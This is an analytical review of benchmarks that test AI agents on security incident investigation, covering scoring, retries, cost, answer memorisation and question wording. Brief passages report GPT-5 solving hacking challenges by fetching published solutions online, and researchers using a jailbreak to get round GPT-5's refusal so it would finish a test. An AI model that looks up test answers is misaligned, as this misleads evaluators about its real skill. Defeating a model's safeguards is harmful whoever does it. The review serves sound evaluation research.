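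A preliminary experiment suggests that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on selected examples, can make it worse at investigating unfamiliar incidents. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 253 successful runs and kept two incidents out of the training data. The overall score barely changed, from 0.293 to 0.298, but the score fell from 0.293 to 0.241 on one of the excluded incidents and from 0.364 to 0.091 on the other. They conclude that the training tied the model too closely to the incidents it had seen. The larger fall, on incident 38, amounts to only three questions.

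The biggest gains in the table come from letting the agent retry when the scoring program marks its answer wrong, so they should be read with care. In best-of-N, the agent gets up to three attempts in all, and the best one counts. Reflection works the same way, except that before each retry the agent criticises its failed attempt and adds the lesson to its instructions.

An agent with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of being right at least once in three independent attempts. Best-of-N would report that 66%, even though each answer still has only a 30% chance of being right. If three runs on the payroll question named the payroll server, the clerk's laptop and a file server, the scoring program would check them against the correct answer and keep the one that matched. An analyst with the same three answers would need to do more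 work to choose between them.

A deployed agent has no answer key to show when to stop trying or which attempt to keep. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this by calling best-of-N an oracle setting. Retries would still be somewhat useful if an analyst could check each answer quickly, for example by opening the one record that should contain it. They would be less useful for a question like "did the attack spread any further?", where checking the answer means repeating the investigation.

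Three attempts with ReAct raised GPT-4o's success rate from 0.354 to 0.563. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have risen to about 0.73, ignoring partial credit, so the agent often failed on the same questions again. Ten attempts with the basic prompt brought GPT-4o from about 0.29 to 0.62, with smaller gains towards the end. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to 0.62 in a single attempt, without help from the scoring program.

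Reflection added little beyond the benefit of extra attempts. Its largest gain over best-of-N on any model was 0.036, and with ReAct on GPT-4o it added nothing. Most of the improvement therefore came from the agent trying again after being told that its answer was wrong.

This also undermines a comparison in Microsoft's October 2025 post, where the company says new models are getting close to the best of these techniques, at 56.3%, without surpassing them. GPT-5 scored 56.2% with one attempt per question, while GPT-4o needed up to three attempts and a scoring program that signaled when to stop, so GPT-5's result is much more impressive than the near-tie suggests.

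### What happens without the alerts

Wu and colleagues removed either the alerts or the raw logs from the database and tested GPT-4o again with the basic prompt and 15 turns. They ran these tests on both the short slice of logs for each incident and the full 44 days of logs.

| Database contents | Slice for the incident | Full 44 days |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logs and alerts | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Raw logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
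| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Without the alerts, the score on the slices fell by 0.047, or 18%. Wu and colleagues conclude that alerts are crucial to an investigation, which seems too strong for a drop only a little larger than chance could produce. But the experiment may understate how much the agent depends on alerts, because the questions still describe what the detection rules found.

More strikingly, removing the raw logs raised the score by 77%. The logs hurt performance because every answer is an entity from an alert, so the alert tables contain everything the agent has to find and the logs mostly add places to search. The strategy prompt tells the agent to start from the alerts, but GPT-4o still scored only 0.273 with it, so this instruction was evidently not enough to prevent unproductive searches elsewhere.

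This result does not justify hiding raw logs from an agent in a real SOC. Suppose no rule had fired when the program started on the payroll server. An agent with only the alerts would find the click and the laptop and conclude that the attack had stopped there. Only the server's process records would show that the attack had continued. ExCyTIn-Bench has no question about activity that triggered no alert, so an agent that uses only the alerts can do well on it and still miss whatever existing detections don't catch.

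The longer time span mattered less than the contents of the database. With everything available, the score fell by only 0.012, which could easily be chance. With alerts only, it fell further, from 0.459 to 0.382, probably because the 44-day alert tables include all eight attacks, some of which produce similar alerts. For example, a slice may contain one suspicious PowerShell command, while the full log contains several.

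These experiments used only GPT-4o. The raw logs might distract a model less if it made fewer mistakes with the database, and the gap between 0.260 and 0.459 would then shrink.

### The dispute over narrow questions

SentinelLABS calls ExCyTIn-Bench the cleanest agent-based benchmark in its review but has two main objections. The first is that the logs, the alerts and the fictional company's cloud all come from the products of one vendor, Microsoft, which also uses the results to improve its own security tools.

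Wu and colleagues reply that their method can be used on other systems because it needs only alerts that list their entities and raw logs that the agent can search. They point to services from Google and Amazon that provide both. Microsoft has also announced a version that would generate questions from a customer's own incidents. However, all the published scores come from one fictional company, so the method's portability is still untested.

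The second objection is that the benchmark measures answers to questions, whereas security teams have to manage incidents. SentinelLABS would like measures such as the time taken to detect an attack, contain it and repair the damage. In its view, the hardest part of the work is deciding which questions to ask, and the benchmark supplies the questions. An agent could answer every question about the payroll attack without suggesting that the server be disconnected.

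Narrow questions make agents easier to compare, because two agents can get the same logs and the same question, and anyone can check whether each answered correctly. A full incident report is closer to an analyst's real work, but graders may disagree about whether it is good. Short answers also make the LLM judge more trustworthy. The hand check of 163 graded runs found no judging errors in the 132 that had an answer to grade. If these decisions are typical, the judge's true error rate is probably below about 2.3%.

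SentinelLABS is also wary of judges from the same company as the models they grade. The judge here is GPT-4o, and many of the agents run on OpenAI's models. The hand check is somewhat reassuring, as is the fact that an Anthropic model got the top score. With answers as short as an account name, the judge has little opportunity to favour a familiar style.

Newer results weaken one part of SentinelLABS's critique. Based on the first version's best score of 0.368, SentinelLABS argued that strong general reasoning does not carry over to security work. The difference between GPT-5's scores at its high and low reasoning settings suggests that much of it does, at least on questions with a single answer in the logs. ExCyTIn-Bench was not built to test whether stronger reasoning also helps an agent decide what to ask.

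## Investigation competitions as tests: cost and memorised answers

Security competitions are a ready source of test questions, because people have already written and checked the questions and assigned points to them. Boss of the SOC (BOTS) is a long-running example from Splunk, a company that sells a SIEM. Splunk created BOTS in 2016 as a capture-the-flag contest for defenders (Splunk, 2018). Capture-the-flag contests usually reward players for breaking into systems and finding hidden strings, and defenders had few comparable ways to practise investigation. More than 20,000 people had taken part in BOTS by the time Splunk released the data from the third edition.

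The first edition, BOTS v1, takes place at a fictional company from the Batman comics. A group called Po1s0n1vy defaces the company's website, and a second attack infects the company with Cerber, a real family of ransomware. Contestants search the company's logs in Splunk and answer questions about what happened. Unlike the questions in ExCyTIn-Bench, most of these build on one another, so they follow the course of an investigation more closely.

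### How agents take part

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave BOTS v1 to agents running on sixteen models in the summer of 2026. They left out a warm-up question and kept the other 31, worth 10,300 points in total. Each agent attempted every question three times, and its score is the average over the three rounds.

A wrong answer earns nothing and reveals the next hint, if there is one. The agent can then try again, but it loses points for the hint. If a question is worth 500 points and its first hint deducts 100, an agent that answers correctly on the second try earns 400. The agent therefore learns when it is wrong, as it did in the retry experiments on ExCyTIn-Bench, but here the extra information usually reduces the points it can earn.

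The agents can list the available data, run searches and open individual events in Splunk. They can also look things up outside the company's logs, as human analysts routinely do. For each question, Kassianik and colleagues allow three calls to VirusTotal (a service that checks files and addresses against known malware), three calls to a paid archive of domain registrations, and five web searches. A keyword filter blocks published solutions to the competition.

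The filter is a sensible precaution. NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by looking up the solution online. In one of them, the model used a command-line program to fetch a write-up. BOTS solutions are also public, for example in tominthebytes's write-up *Splunk Boss of the SOC (BOTS)*.

For 23 of the 31 questions, the prompt includes the official answers to the earlier questions that the current one depends on. The longest chains have five questions, so an agent starts the last one with four correct answers. In a similar test about the payroll attack, an agent that was asked where the program spread would be given the clerk's account and the program's hash, even if it had failed to find either.

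This removes one of the main difficulties of a long investigation. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes five steps in a row only 59% of the time. On BOTS, an early mistake loses it the points for only that question. The 23 dependent questions carry 8,800 points, or 85% of the total, so the score mostly measures how well an agent continues an investigation that someone else has started correctly.

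The supplied answers don't make the dependent questions trivial, however. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.4% of the points on these questions and 96.3% on the eight independent ones, while GPT-5.5 earned 79.5% and 89.7%. The dependent questions are worth twice as many points on average and are probably harder.

### Scores, tool calls and spending

The table gives the results from June and July 2026. The tool calls and costs cover all 93 attempts.

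| Model | Limit per question | Share of points | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 93.9% | 603 | $28.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 92.1% | 1,567 | $33.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 91.4% | 1,357 | $44.29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 88.4% | 309 | $32.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 83.7% | 1,867 | $29.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 81.0% | 1,481 | $56.42 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $2.10 | 77.8% | 3,363 | $71.82 |
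| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $4.20 | 73.9% | 4,938 | $39.29 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 73.0% | 4,450 | $43.50 |

Claude Opus 4.8 used six or seven tool calls per attempt, whereas DeepSeek v4 Flash with the higher limit used about 53 and scored 20 points lower. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success depends more on disciplined use of tools than on the number of calls. The two DeepSeek models fit this conclusion, but the pattern is weaker among the top scorers, where GPT-5.6 Terra made five times as many calls as Claude Fable 5 and scored higher. Many calls may also be a sign of difficulty, since an agent that can't find an answer keeps searching.

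Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a similar result from a test in which agents diagnose faults in IT systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%. Long runs did badly partly because the test penalises agents for naming extra causes.

The costs include the model and the paid lookups but not the Splunk searches. A real SOC pays for the computers that run those searches and for the analysts who review the results, so the table probably understates the cost of an agent that makes thousands of calls. Even with the searches excluded, DeepSeek v4 Flash cost more than Claude Opus 4.8 in both runs. A model's price per token (the unit of text for which developers charge) is a poor guide to the cost of an investigation if the model needs ten times as many tokens. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) found almost no association between price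 and accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.04) among commercial models on multiple-choice security tests.

With 31 questions, small differences in score mean little. Kassianik and colleagues estimate that Claude Opus 4.8's lead of 12.8 points over GPT-5.5 could have been anywhere from 0.9 to 27.4 points with a different sample of similar questions. The scoring rule also affects the results. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually answered 97.8% of its questions correctly, against 96.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, but it earned fewer points because of hints and the different values of the questions.

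Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting to high improved its score by only 0.4 points, to 81.4%. On ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-5 gained nearly 19 points between its low and high settings. The two results are compatible because the ExCyTIn-Bench comparison used a different model and a larger change in setting. Still, longer reasoning evidently doesn't always help an agent search logs.

### What a bigger budget buys

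Kassianik and colleagues also ran many of the models on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions in which the agent attacks a practice target to recover a hidden string. To see what the last part of the budget contributed, they used completed runs to calculate the score each agent would have had if it had stopped after spending $0.80 per challenge or question.

| Model | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full run | BOTS, $0.80 | BOTS, full run |
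|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

Their explanation is that attackers and investigators use extra money differently. An attacker with a larger budget can explore longer, run more commands and recover from false starts. An investigator often spends the extra money on more searches after missing the important field or failing to check an earlier step. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds a plausible reason, which is that attackers get feedback when an exploit works, whereas defenders get more noise. If an agent searches the wrong log for the payroll clerk's account, another forty searches of that log won't reveal the mistake.

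The figures only partly support the researchers' account. GPT-5.5 gained more on BOTS than on Cybench. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 2.6 points on BOTS and 18.8 on Cybench, but it had little room to improve on BOTS. After spending $0.80 per question, it had 8.7 points left to gain on BOTS and 44.4 on Cybench. It gained 30% of those points on BOTS and 42% on Cybench, which is a much smaller difference. DeepSeek v4 Flash fits the account best, since it gained ten points on Cybench and none on BOTS.

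They also tested DeepSeek v4 Flash with its limit on BOTS doubled from $2.10 to $4.20 per question. The score rose by 0.9 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 6.9. But the agent didn't know its budget, and the second run cost less in total than the first. Attempts cost about $0.42 on average, so most must have ended far below the new limit. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 14 of the 93 attempts, however much money remained. Raising the spending limit made little difference, but this would be stronger evidence if the agent had used the extra money.

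More expensive runs sometimes find more. In a test by the security company Simbian, agents search raw logs for an attack. Black Hat MEA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of the targets at $17.98 per run, while Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. Because these are different models, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to spending and how much to ability.

### The same models ten days later

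Kassianik and colleagues ran the three GPT-5.6 models on BOTS on 13 July 2026 and again on 23 July. Between the two runs, their account passed the first level of an OpenAI verification scheme.

| Model | BOTS, 13 July | BOTS, 23 July | Cybench, before | Cybench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 78.8% | 9.4% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 77.9% | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 71.2% | 79.5% | 72.6% |

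Sol's score on Cybench may have risen because verification made it less likely to refuse. It had refused 106 of its 117 attempts in the first run. Refusals can't explain the fall on BOTS, where none of the three models had refused anything in the first run. All three scores fell by 12 to 14 points, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a change in OpenAI's service or in the test set-up. The researchers don't attribute the change to verification alone, since the date and other conditions also differed.

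The drop is about as large as Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5, so comparing models tested on different days could easily mislead. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 87.1% on 23 July, which is below the first results for Sol and Terra but well above their results from the same day.

### Answering without the logs

A more serious problem with the high scores is that some models have already memorised many of the answers. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. BOTS v1 is especially exposed because Splunk's *Boss of the SOC Scoring Server, Questions and Answers, and Dataset!* announced in May 2018 that anyone could download the logs and request the questions and answers. People have used them for training ever since.

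Kassianik and colleagues tested for contamination by taking away all of the model's tools. Without the logs, the model had to answer from the question alone, or from the question and the official answers to earlier questions. They ran each version of the test once.

| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, with earlier answers | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
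| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |

GPT-5.5 earned more than half the points without seeing any records. It could therefore have produced much of its 81% full-agent score from memory, which that score alone doesn't show. The results for Terra and Fable are more encouraging, because both scored around 90% with tools and below 20% from the question alone.

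Subtracting a no-tools score from the full score gives a rough estimate of investigation skill. The middle column is the fairer one to subtract, because the full agents also had the earlier answers. That leaves 68.5 points for Fable, 19.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 18.9 for GPT-5.5. Subtracting the question-only column instead leaves 73.8, 43.9 and 26.1, which widens the gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 from 0.2 points to 17.8.

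Even the fairer subtraction goes wrong, because an agent may remember an answer that it could also have found. Let F be the full score, m the share of points that the model can earn from memory, s the share that it could earn by investigation alone, and b the share that it could earn either way. If the agent succeeds whenever at least one method works, then

F = m + s − b, so s = F − m + b.

Subtraction gives F − m and leaves out b, which the experiment doesn't measure. Since b can be anything from 0 to m, the model's real skill could be anywhere between F − m and F. That range is 19.1% to 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, which is hardly informative, and 68.5% to 88.4% for Fable. A low no-tools score is therefore useful mainly because memory can then explain less of the result.

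The no-tools score is also an imperfect measure of m. It may be too high, because a model can sometimes work out an answer from the question, earlier answers or general knowledge. Splunk put real file hashes and internet domains in the data, so a model that has read security reports about Cerber may know a fact that an experienced analyst would also know. Using that knowledge isn't cheating, but it means the question doesn't test whether the model can search the logs.

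It may also be too low. A model that avoids guessing might not name a machine without evidence, but still pick out the memorised name when it appears in a search result. It might also have memorised which log contains the answer, but not the answer itself. Fable's 14.6% doesn't rule out either kind of help.

Memorised answers also complicate the findings about cost. An agent that has memorised the answer needs only one search to confirm it, so part of Claude Opus 4.8's efficiency could come from familiarity with the competition. Memorisation can't fully explain short runs, since Fable made the fewest calls and had memorised little, at least by this test.

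### Separating memory from investigation

Kassianik and colleagues recommend several checks for public tests, starting with no-tools runs like their own, which cost little and give an early warning of memorised answers. A related check is to make the agent commit to an answer before its first search. The tester can then take the questions the agent got wrong at that stage and count how many it solved once it had the logs.

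Transcripts help show whether the agent found the answer by investigating. Elastic, another SIEM company, grades tool calls as well as text in its own evaluation, because a model can report a VirusTotal result without calling VirusTotal. An agent that submits the right server before opening any record of it has probably remembered or guessed the answer. Even if the agent opened a supporting record first, it may have searched for a name it already knew.

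Altering the questions is a stronger check on memorisation if it changes the answers. Rewording "Which server did the program reach?" leaves the server's name the same, so a model that has memorised the name can still succeed. If the tester renames the server throughout the logs, the memorised name becomes wrong and the agent has to find the new one. The tester has to change every log consistently, or the agent can no longer follow the evidence from one log to the next. Real malware is harder to disguise, because changing a file's hash in the BOTS data would also make the VirusTotal lookup fail.

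Private holdouts avoid this by keeping some questions and logs unpublished. Outsiders then can't check the questions for mistakes, and a tester who sends them to a commercial model has to trust the provider not to train on them. Fresh incidents, from after a model's training, protect against memorised answers for a while without secrecy. In an older example from programming, according to *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that the contest site Codeforces had published before 5 September 2021, but none of those it was given from after that date. Fresh incidents still need to be about as hard as the old ones, or a lower score could mean that the new attack was more difficult.

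### Later editions

BOTS v2 and v3 are newer, but neither is private or fresh. Splunk (2019) released the v2 data and offered the questions and answers on request, and Splunk's *Boss of the SOC v3 Dataset Released!* made the same offer for v3. Both would still broaden the test, because v2 has 51 questions about an intrusion at another fictional company, Frothly, and v3 has 58, many involving cloud services. In July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues wrote that comparable results for several models on these editions were not yet available.

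Some individual results have been reported, but they are hard to interpret. In *Breaking BOTS*, a conference talk from December 2025, Meyerovich and Breda said that their agents solved most of BOTS in under ten minutes, compared with a full day for people. A published summary of a later talk with the same title (Meyerovich, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56% with no special instructions, and that an agent that investigated the whole incident before seeing any questions scored 100%. Investigating first is closer to what a SOC does, and it partly answers SentinelLABS's complaint that the questions guide the agent. But the summary doesn't name the edition, and Meyerovich's company, Graphistry, sells investigation software. Claude Opus 4.8 could answer so much of v1 without the logs that a perfect score on an old edition would also need a no-tools control.

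Splunk's newest competition, the 2026 edition (BOTS11), would be a better test because models trained before the event could not have memorised its answers. Smit's *The Hunt is On* describes its new storylines and investigations, which involve a group of fictional companies under attack. Access may be difficult, though. Meyerovich and Breda say that after they announced their results, BOTS and similar contests began to prohibit AI agents.

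## Tests that give the model the evidence

When an agent gets an investigation wrong, it can be hard to tell why. Suppose it reports that the attack on the payroll clerk stopped at the laptop. It may never have opened the payroll server's process records, or it may have opened them and failed to recognise the copied program. A tester can distinguish these cases by giving the model the records and asking what happened. If the model still misses the program, better searching won't help, because the model is misreading the records.

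### Multiple-choice questions about malware

The simplest version of this test gives the model a document and a question, but no tools. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, takes this form. It has 609 questions about sandbox reports, which record what a malicious program did on an isolated machine, and 588 about published reports on attackers, malware or software flaws.

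A question may have several correct options, and the model scores only if it picks all of them and nothing else. A model that finds three of four correct options gets zero. Random guessing would get about 0.6% of the malware questions right, or 4.3% if the guesser always picked one option. The models scored far above chance on both the malware and threat-report questions. They got 23–34% of the malware questions right. On the threat reports, they scored 43–53% from images of the pages, and 5 to 10 points more from extracted text.

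The malware scores date from October 2025, when the researchers corrected a bug in the test's code. SentinelLABS quotes the uncorrected figures, which ran from the teens to the high 20s. The corrected results cover only models older than GPT-5 and Claude 4.

Newer models still miss evidence they are given. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 evidence from 49 malware samples and five replayed attack campaigns. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless noise better than fixed rules did, but found only a fraction of the indicators that human analysts had labelled.

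### Finding attacks in system logs

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested five models on operating-system logs, which record events such as a program opening a file or contacting an address. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios from Linux and Windows machines, 36 with an attack and 15 without. The researchers staged 25 of them and took the other 26 from OpTC, a public collection of logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. There are four tasks:

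- **Classification:** decide whether the logs show an attack or a false alarm.
- **Persistence:** find changes that would let an attacker keep access, such as a new account.
- **Lateral movement:** find connections that could give an attacker control of another machine, like the jump from the clerk's laptop to the payroll server.
- **Data exfiltration:** find files that someone has copied out of the system.

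The models have no tools. Because many logs are too long for one prompt, a program cuts them into chunks, and the model reads each chunk separately. The table shows the combined totals for the staged and OpTC scenarios, with the logs in a compact format.

| Task and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: true-positive rate (10 attacks) | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
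| Classification: false-positive rate (166 chunks) | 9% | 7% | 81% | 80% | 14% |
| Persistence: true-positive rate (9 cases) | 56% | 78% | 89% | 78% | 44% |
| Persistence: false reports | 3 | 8 | 42 | 25 | 18 |
| Lateral movement: true-positive rate (24 cases) | 8% | 21% | 46% | 50% | 21% |
| Lateral movement: false reports | 3 | 12 | 45 | 41 | 19 |
| Exfiltration: true-positive rate (7 cases) | 100% | 71% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
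| Exfiltration: false reports | 3 | 4 | 37 | 18 | 5 |

The table gives counts of false reports for the last three tasks because their false-positive rates are misleading. Anand and colleagues divide the number of false reports by the number of log lines, and each task has more than 70,000 lines, so every model's rate is below 0.06%. But 45 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 56 reports of lateral movement were wrong, and an analyst would have to check all 56.

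Perfect classification scores can also overstate how well a model recognises attacks, because a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of that scenario, even the wrong one. The five OpTC attacks in this task are each three to seven chunks long. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80% of harmless chunks, and a model that flagged chunks at random at that rate would have about a 99% chance of getting credit for all five attacks. GPT-5 flagged 8% of the harmless OpTC chunks, and random flagging at that rate would produce a perfect score only about 0.5% of the time. GPT-5 evidently recognised the attacks, but Gemini's perfect score is almost no evidence that it did.

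The models did best on exfiltration. GPT-5 found all seven cases with only three false reports, which would be a manageable workload. But seven cases is a small sample, and a model that finds only two-thirds of such thefts on average would have about a 6% chance of finding them all.

Larger models did not always do better. On F1, which combines precision and recall, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched or beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four tasks in the compact format. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini on classification and exfiltration, roughly tied with it on persistence and scored lower on lateral movement. Anand and colleagues also compare the best of three smaller models with the best of two larger ones, which slightly favours the smaller group because it has more chances at a high score. Still, a SOC could reasonably try a cheap model first. All five models date from 2025, so the ranking is of little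 help in choosing a current one.

### Why harmless activity looked suspicious

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised. In 18 of them, the models' explanations relied heavily on the names of programs, scripts or tasks. For example, one machine had a scheduled task called "clear_logs" that ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat", and Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation described the task's name as the most damning evidence. The explanations for 17 of the 19 also cited the order of events, such as one system program starting another, which then ran a script.

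An attacker might well delete security logs, but so might an administrator whose disk is full. An analyst would find out who created the task and whether other machines run it. The models could not, and one more query might have eliminated some of these false alarms. AuditBench therefore shows how models judge a short extract from the logs, and they may judge it more harshly than they would judge the same activity in a full investigation.

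Some labels may be doubtful. Four of the 19 involved activity such as switching off a system integrity check, which security teams might reasonably treat differently. Anand and colleagues kept DARPA's benign label for all four.

Most of the false alarms, about 350, were each raised by only one or two models, so the researchers suggest combining several models to reduce them. Requiring three models to agree would remove most false alarms, but it could also discard real attacks. The loss could be large for lateral movement, where GPT-5 found 2 of 24 cases and two other models found 5 each.

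### Shorter logs and different prompts

A raw system log may use many lines to record one program writing to one file. The compact format turns the log into a graph and gives each link one line, such as "this program wrote to this file". In one staged scenario, it reduced 1,229,728 lines to 5,198.

The compact format helped some models and hurt others. Llama 4 Maverick had a higher F1 with it on all four tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs on all four. On persistence, GPT-5 mini scored 0.80 with compact logs and 0.57 with raw ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.47 with compact logs and 1.00 with raw ones. That comparison included only five attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Deason and colleagues also shortened their sandbox reports and found no significant difference for any model they tried.

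Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Anand and colleagues wrote a second version with more precise task definitions, examples of attacker behaviour, and instructions to weigh the evidence for and against an attack. For exfiltration, it also excluded system-generated and temporary files. With compact logs, GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.58 on persistence and from 0.12 to 0.62 on exfiltration, mostly because it produced fewer false alarms. On classification, the new prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 0.17 to 0.45 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.22 to 0.13.

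All the results in the table use the second prompt. The researchers refined it using false alarms from some of the test's own scenarios, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new logs.

Scores also depend on the cut-off for counting an answer. Under the second prompt, the model rates suspicion as low, medium or high, and only "high" counts as reporting an attack. If "medium" counted too, GPT-5 would find 9 of the 24 cases of lateral movement instead of 2, but its false-positive rate on classification would rise from 9% to 37%.

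Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Adding one sentence about how the test graded malware clean-up raised Claude Opus 5.5's success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore only mean that the prompt suited one of them better.

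### Examining evidence with forensic tools

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more to do. Its benchmark, SIABench, supplies files from an incident, such as recorded network traffic, a copy of a computer's memory or a malicious document. The agent works on a Linux machine with forensic tools and can install more. It runs commands on the files, reads the output and answers a series of questions. It has to find the relevant evidence in the files, but it doesn't have to decide which machine to collect evidence from.

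The 25 incidents and 229 questions come from free exercises on three training sites for security analysts. The table covers 6 of the 11 models and shows the average share of questions they answered correctly in each incident.

| Model | Easy (12 incidents) | Medium (10) | Hard (3) | All 25 | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 81% | 58% | 82% | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 80% | 53% | 81% | 5 |
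| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 68% | 43% | 71% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 51% | 30% | 58% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 62% | 40% | 30% | 49% | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 1% | 0% | 7% | 0 |

Scores fall as difficulty rises, and they also vary with the type of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered all ten questions about the hard network recording but 5 of 15 about the hard memory copy. GPT-5's results need a caveat because the model flagged the questions as policy violations, and the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards) to make it finish the test.

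An agent that answers 82% of questions correctly still leaves most incidents incomplete. With about nine questions per incident, it would fully solve about four of the 25 incidents if its mistakes were independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved eight, which suggests that its mistakes are concentrated in some incidents. Jajodia and colleagues report that the best models fail mainly because some questions depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that can't extract a malicious PDF from the network recording also fails the later questions about that PDF. Kassianik and colleagues avoided this in their competition test by supplying the earlier answers.

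SIABench also has 135 network alerts, each with a recording of the traffic, and the agent has to decide whether each alert is a true or false positive. GPT-5 correctly classified 52 of the 55 true alerts and all 80 false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 54 true alerts and 73 false ones. These results look much better than those on AuditBench, and several differences between the tests could explain the gap. The alert identifies what the agent should check, and the agent can query the recording instead of judging a chunk in one reading. The traffic also comes from two public research datasets, so a model might already have learned which addresses belong to the attackers. GPT-5's success here doesn't mean it would be as reliable when it has to look for the evidence itself.

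### Questions that give away the attack

Jajodia and colleagues noticed that many of the training questions contained part of the answer. One was "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" In a port scan, one machine tries many connection points on another to see which are open. The question already includes the facts that a scan took place and that one address was responsible, so the agent only has to choose an address.

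They changed the question to ask first whether there was any evidence of port scanning, and only then which address was responsible. In their example, GPT-4o-mini answered the original question by looking at which addresses had communicated, and named the target of the scan instead of its source. With the new wording, it counted connections to each port and named the correct address. The original, leading question had made the task look easier than it was, and the model had skipped checking for a scan.

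Removing a hint can also make a question harder. An exercise about a copy of a computer's memory asked which PHP file, a type of web page, the attacker had visited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for ".php" and found it. When the researchers dropped the mention of PHP and asked only whether the attacker had visited a web address pointing to a file, the model searched for programs and compressed files, found nothing useful and gave up. Both examples are single runs, so they show how wording can matter but not how much it changes the overall score.

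With the new wording, the agent still knows to look for a port scan, much as a question in ExCyTIn-Bench mentions the suspicious inbox rule. Because all 25 incidents are real attacks, an agent that assumes the answer to "is there any evidence?" is yes will usually be right. In a more neutral test, the agent would have to say what happened in the recording, and some recordings would contain no attack.

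### Exercises from after the training cutoff

The exercises have public solutions, which the models may have memorised. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the scenarios and renamed files to make recall less likely, then tested some models on newer exercises. On seven network exercises published after April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 41 of 68 questions (60%) and GPT-4o answered 25 (37%). The researchers conclude that contamination had little effect on the results, because Claude stayed ahead and both models still struggled to solve whole incidents.

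That conclusion is a little too strong, because memorisation could raise both models' scores without changing their order. A better comparison is with their scores on SIABench's own network exercises. Adjusted to the same mix of difficulty levels, those scores average about 67% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. On the new exercises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 7 points lower and GPT-4o about 12 points lower. With 68 questions, the drops could be due to chance, slightly harder exercises or some memorisation.

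GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions in four exercises published after September 2024. This is encouraging, but the questions were probably easy, because GPT-4o correctly answered 15 of them. The researchers did not run this check on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top scorer, because its training data ran to July 2025 and few newer exercises had verified answers.

### What to search next, and when to stop

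When a test supplies the evidence, someone has already made some of the investigator's decisions. For most of the OpTC attacks in AuditBench, Anand and colleagues located the attack and kept 20 seconds of logs around it. A model that reads those 20 seconds correctly has not shown that it could find them in a day's records. SIABench leaves more decisions to the agent, which chooses its own commands, but the relevant files are already on the machine.

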